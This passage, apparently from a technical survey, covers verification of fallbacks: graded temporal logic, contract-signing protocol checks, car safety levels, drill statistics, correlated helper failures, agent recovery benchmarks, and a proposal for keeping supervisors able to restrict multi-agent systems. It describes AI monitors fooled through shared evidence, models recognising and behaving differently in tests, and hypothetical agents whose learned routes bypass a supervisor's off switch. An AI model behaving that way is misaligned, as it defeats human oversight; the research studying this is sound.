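| Almost always | He misses some nights, but after a certain date he never misses another |
| Again and again | He keeps missing nights, but he always comes back |
| At least once | He works for a while and then leaves for good |
| Never | He doesn't turn up at all |

A → G gets the top grade if the guarantee's grade is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise it gets the guarantee's grade. Any grade below the top counts as a degree of failure.

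If the gatekeeper is ill for a week, the assumption holds "almost always". If the traveller gets home every night except during that week, the guarantee also holds "almost always", and the specification gets the top grade. If he moves into an inn that week and never goes home again, the guarantee holds only "at least once", so the specification fails. Under ordinary logic, the specification would be satisfied in both cases. The flight control system that permanently stops serving all its planes when the hundredth arrives would also fail under this rule.

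The grades measure how often a condition holds, not how long or how badly it fails. An absence of ten years gets the same grade as an absence of one night, provided the gatekeeper then returns for good. The designer also has to model harm carefully. Suppose the car ahead once brakes harder than assumed, and the car behind hits it. If she models the collision as one bad moment, the assumption and the guarantee both hold "almost always", and the specification gets the top grade despite the crash. She can prevent this by modelling a crash as a state that the cars never leave.

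Murano and colleagues prove that grading does not increase the worst-case complexity of checking. However, the basic version grades only what coalitions can enforce. Comparing an assumption with a guarantee over the same course of events, as in the examples above, requires a fuller version called rATL*. Checking it has doubly exponential complexity in the worst case, as does checking its ungraded counterpart.

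### Checking an exchange protocol

Contract signing is a good test of these methods because the protocols are short and the signers may be dishonest. In *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, Kremer and Raskin (2003) modelled several optimistic protocols as games, wrote the requirements in ATL and checked them automatically with the model checker Mocha.

Fairness, for example, can take this form:

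not ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F (Bob has Alice's signature, and not ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F Alice has Bob's).

The formula means that Bob can't force a situation in which he has Alice's signature and she has no way left to get his. It nests a question about Alice's options inside one about Bob's. A tool that only lists possible runs can't easily handle this, because Alice may have had an option that she didn't use in a given run. *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* cites the ability to reason about strategies as Mocha's advantage over an earlier tool. If the designer puts the network on Bob's side, he can also delay Alice's messages. The designer must then assume that the network eventually delivers them, or Alice could never be sure of reaching the third party.

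In an earlier paper, *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (2002), the same two researchers checked a pair of contract-signing protocols for abuse-freeness, a property meant to stop a signer from proving to outsiders that she controls the outcome. When they wrote this property in ATL, they found that the existing definition was ambiguous and proposed a stronger one. Proving that a protocol met the wrong requirement would have been little use to the signers. Later researchers used Mocha to find an attack on a published protocol for three signers.

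### Agents outside the model

Mocha handles only finite models, but a real attacker can make up infinitely many different messages. Kähler, Küsters and Truderung studied such an attacker, who also controls the network. Under reasonable assumptions about the protocols, a computer can still check all of Kremer and Raskin's requirements. But the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

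Even this stronger result covers only the agents and moves in the model. In the gate example, a checker will confirm that the traveller and the gatekeeper can together force a return. But if the modeller left out the town council, which can change the lock, the traveller may still be locked out even though the proof is correct. If the modeller adds the council as a player who may act at any time, the checker will find that the traveller and the gatekeeper cannot force a return. A language-model agent with a web browser is especially hard to model because it can do many things the designer didn't think to list.

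Proofs about physical systems rely on similar assumptions. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) study a kind of shield for cars that checks the level of risk at fixed intervals. They aim to prove automatically that it checks often enough to notice danger, and that the backup controller returns the car to low risk within a set time without entering a "bad" state.

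For a car following another, they build the levels from the RSS safe distance. The levels below use the speeds and braking from the earlier example, with a check every half second.

| Level | Gap to the car ahead | Consecutive misjudgements the car can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | At least 73.4 metres | Two |
| Safe | 56.5 to 73.4 metres | One |
| Unsafe | 40.4 to 56.5 metres | None |
| Bad | Less than 40.4 metres | Too late |

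RSS alone has only two levels, safe and unsafe, so there would be no room to recover before reaching the bad one.

The definition of home matters here too. Nigam and Talcott's original levels for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing were hard to use, because the boundaries between them almost coincide when the car moves slowly. They solved this by also counting a car as "safer" if it was very slow or far away. Their model assumes that the pedestrian crosses in a straight line at a constant 1 to 4 metres per second, so it doesn't cover a child who runs back for a dropped toy.

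### Drills

A test uses the real helpers, so it can reveal things that a modeller left out. Suppose a fallback has worked in all of 300 drills. If it really failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. In general, n drills without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 drills raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

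These figures apply only if the drills resemble real use. A gatekeeper who opens the gate on 300 mild afternoons may not open it in a storm, when doing so is much harder. Helpers that are language models may recognise a drill. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that current models can often tell tests from real use, and *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that models behave differently in the two.

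Drills can also reduce the cooperation they are supposed to measure. A supplier that receives 300 test cancellations will probably notice and may raise its fees. The firm could arrange the drills with the supplier in advance, but then the supplier's staff would know they were drills. A reasonable compromise is to test the software often in a simulated shop and cancel a few real orders each year. The real cancellations can catch gross errors, such as a refund address that no longer works, but there are too few of them to establish that the failure rate is low.

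### Helpers that fail together

A second helper can make a fallback much more reliable. Suppose the town has two gates, and each gatekeeper is absent one night in ten. If their absences are independent, both are away on 1 per cent of nights. But if they go to the same parties, both may be away on the same 10 per cent of nights, in which case the second gate doesn't make the fallback any more reliable.

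Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two checks on an agent's work, and it applies to helpers as well:

chance that both fail = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If gatekeeper A is away on 10 per cent of nights and gatekeeper B is away on half of those, both are away on 5 per cent of nights. B's overall record doesn't reveal this, so a designer has to check how often B fails when A does. Wang and colleagues warn that copies of one language model tend to share errors. Two copies that each fail 10 per cent of the time may therefore fail together close to 10 per cent of the time, and replacing one with a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

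Helpers can also share a source of information. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments. In the study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 per cent.

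A designer can detect whether two helpers tend to fail together by drilling both at the same time. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, then in 300 joint drills both should fail about three times if their failures are independent, and about 30 times if they always fail together. Drilling them on different days would show the same 10 per cent failure rate for each but could miss the connection.

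Shared failures are less of a problem when the traveller needs both helpers. If the single gate has two locks and each keeper is away one night in ten, the traveller is stranded on 19 per cent of nights (1 − 0.9²) when the keepers' absences are independent. He is stranded on only 10 per cent when the keepers are brothers who are always away together.

### How seldom anyone measures recovery

Few researchers who work on language-model agents have studied recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27, about 6 per cent, provide any mechanism for rolling back decisions that the stored information affected. None reports how often recovery succeeds, or what resources it requires, after the stored information has become corrupted. By comparison, 269 works deal with retrieving information.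 Ding and colleagues call their collection a map of the field, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low count is unlikely to result from looking in the wrong places.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a simple model. At each step, an agent has a 3 per cent chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If it has a 25 per cent chance of correcting an existing error at each step, that figure rises to about 60 per cent.

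They then examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

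Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These results probably understate how well recovery works in general, because the sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded. A language model also annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues didn't check its labels against human ones. In 92 of the runs no agent changed anything in an outside system, so the study can't show how well agents recover after making such a change.

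Newer systems are meant to do better. Wang and colleagues list what several of them still depend on.

| What the system does | What it still depends on |
|---|---|
| Logs irreversible effects, and consults the log after restoring the agent | Someone identifying which effects are irreversible |
| Holds back outgoing actions until it has checked them together | Correct checks, and approval for the actions it releases |
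| Decides whether restoring or merging runs is safe, with machine-checked proofs | A complete record of the run and a model of the policy |
| Saves the agent's context together with its environment | An environment that it can save |
| Redoes only the work that a change has made invalid | A record of which steps depend on which |
| Runs compensating actions for remote changes | Compensations that exist and succeed |
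| Rejects out-of-date proposals just before they take effect | An authoritative service and a list of dependencies |

All of them also depend on how outside companies treat actions that have already taken effect. Rolling back the agent can even make matters worse, because the restored agent may have no record of paying a bill and pay it again. If the second request differs slightly from the first, the payment company's check for duplicates won't detect it.

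Benchmarks for recovery are starting to appear. Wang and colleagues report that simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the outside effect in 53 per cent of *UndoBench* trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching an identifying key to every request reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The key is simple to add, but the company receiving the request has to check it. CUA-Recovery starts agents on a computer desktop where something has already gone wrong, and they recognised the error at most 44 per cent of the time. UndoBench injects only one fault per run, so it doesn't test what happens when the helper responsible for the recovery also fails.

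### A restriction that stops working

A fallback can pass every check and then stop working because the agents around it have improved. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company run by several kinds of agent. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes.

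Checkers then learn to keep verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken links better. Deliveries become faster, and all of them comply with the rules. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker uses a repaired link to send a dispatcher a stored route, and vehicles keep entering the region even though every agent has acted within its role.

The supervisor's home state is "no vehicles entering the region", and she could return to it only because the dispatchers needed something from her. She can still use her off switch at any time, but it no longer stops the vehicles. Off-switch games model a different problem, which is whether a machine will let its supervisor use the switch.

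Han and Boyle suggest adding a *dispatch gate* before this happens. The program that sends out vehicles would accept a request only if it came with a current authorisation for the region. Checkers could keep their old routes, because a route would be useless without an authorisation. This aim is narrower than restoring an earlier state, because the agents keep what they have learned and the supervisor removes only their ability to produce a particular effect.

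### The revocability frontier

Han and Boyle score each possible intervention J on two measures, given the system's history h. Its *risk* is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect over a fixed period, allowing for a declared list of ways in which the agents might adapt. Its *service* is how much useful work continues. If e is the highest acceptable risk and u is the lowest acceptable level of service, the usable interventions are

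F(h) = {J : risk of J ≤ e and service of J ≥ u}.

The *revocability frontier* is the lowest risk that the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. The frontier moves as the agents learn. The system stays reversible, in Han and Boyle's sense, as long as F(h) contains at least one intervention at every step.

Suppose the supervisor accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent and wants at least 90 per cent of normal service in the other regions. The figures in the table are invented.

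| Intervention | Risk before learning | Risk after learning | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Dispatch gate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the agents learn, she can withhold routes or use the gate. Afterwards, she can use only the gate. Without it, she would have to either tolerate vehicles in the closed region or stop every delivery.

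An intervention can also work even if the supervisor has no good reason to believe it will. Han and Boyle call an intervention *effective* if it meets both limits given what has actually happened, and *justified* if it meets them in every history consistent with the supervisor's records. Suppose a dispatcher may have passed its authority to another agent, and nobody logged such transfers. If the gate still stops every vehicle, it is effective, but it isn't justified because the records don't rule out an agent that can bypass it. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly require one return policy to work in every possible world.

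### Replacing a fallback before it fails

Han and Boyle call the move from an old mechanism to a new one a *control handoff*. The supervisor first tests that the replacement blocks the prohibited effect while other work continues. She then makes sure she has the right to use it, carries over any restrictions already in force, and retires the old mechanism only when the change leaves no gap.

The town could install a keypad a month before the gatekeeper retires and have the traveller try it from outside while the gatekeeper can still let him in. If the keypad doesn't work, the traveller loses a few minutes, rather than possibly having no way home because the town waited until the gatekeeper had gone.

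If the supervisor cuts a communication link to stop deliveries, a repair agent may mistake the cut for a fault and restore the link. Han and Boyle therefore suggest letting repair agents propose changes but not approve them. A separate process, which the agents can't modify, would approve only repairs that leave existing restrictions in force.

They propose a *revocability record*, which lists the assumptions behind each intervention and the events that should trigger a new check. The table shows one record for the dispatch gate and another for the firm that may want to cancel its chairs. The entries for the chairs and the evidence for the gate are illustrative.

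| Entry | Dispatch gate | Chair refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Refuse dispatches without a current authorisation | Cancel before the chairs ship |
| Effect it should prevent | Vehicles entering a closed region | Losing more than $300 on unwanted chairs |
| Changes it should withstand | Checkers keeping routes, and repair agents restoring links | Routine changes in price and stock |
| Evidence | Tests with stored routes and repaired links | Simulated cancellations and a few real ones |
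| Service to preserve | Deliveries to other regions | The firm's other orders |
| Events that trigger a new check | A new link, or a transfer of dispatch authority | A new version of either helper's agent, new fee rules, or both helpers adopting the same model |

Anyone proposing an update would have to state which entries it preserves, which it replaces and which it leaves without support. The agents' reports about who holds authority aren't enough, because the supervisor is trying to restrict those agents.

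A record can't list a bypass that nobody has foreseen. Han and Boyle acknowledge that the dispatch gate is easy to add once the bypass is known, but that the bypass is hard to foresee. Regular drills would help, because the supervisor might then find out, before she urgently needs to keep vehicles out of a closed region, that they still enter it.

Somebody also has to decide who may weaken a fallback. An update that lets dispatchers transfer their authority would speed up deliveries, but the people who gain from the speed may not bear the added risk. Han and Boyle suggest that permission to speed things up shouldn't include permission to give up control. They also propose, as a starting point for debate, that an authorised supervisor could impose a restriction immediately, subject to later review, while lifting it would require new evidence and independent approval. This seems sensible for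 a closed region, though stopping a service quickly can harm people who depend on it.

Han and Boyle's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its delivery company example is hypothetical, and it gives no method for calculating the worst-case risk of a real group of language-model agents. It does outline a test in which researchers would start several copies of a system from the same history, vary what the agents remember and delegate, and issue the same restriction to each copy. They would then measure how often the prohibited effect still occurred and how much useful work continued. If careful handoffs did no better than a simple gate, designers would not need them. Restrictions across several organisations would be harder to test, because no single supervisor controls every route by which the agents could act.
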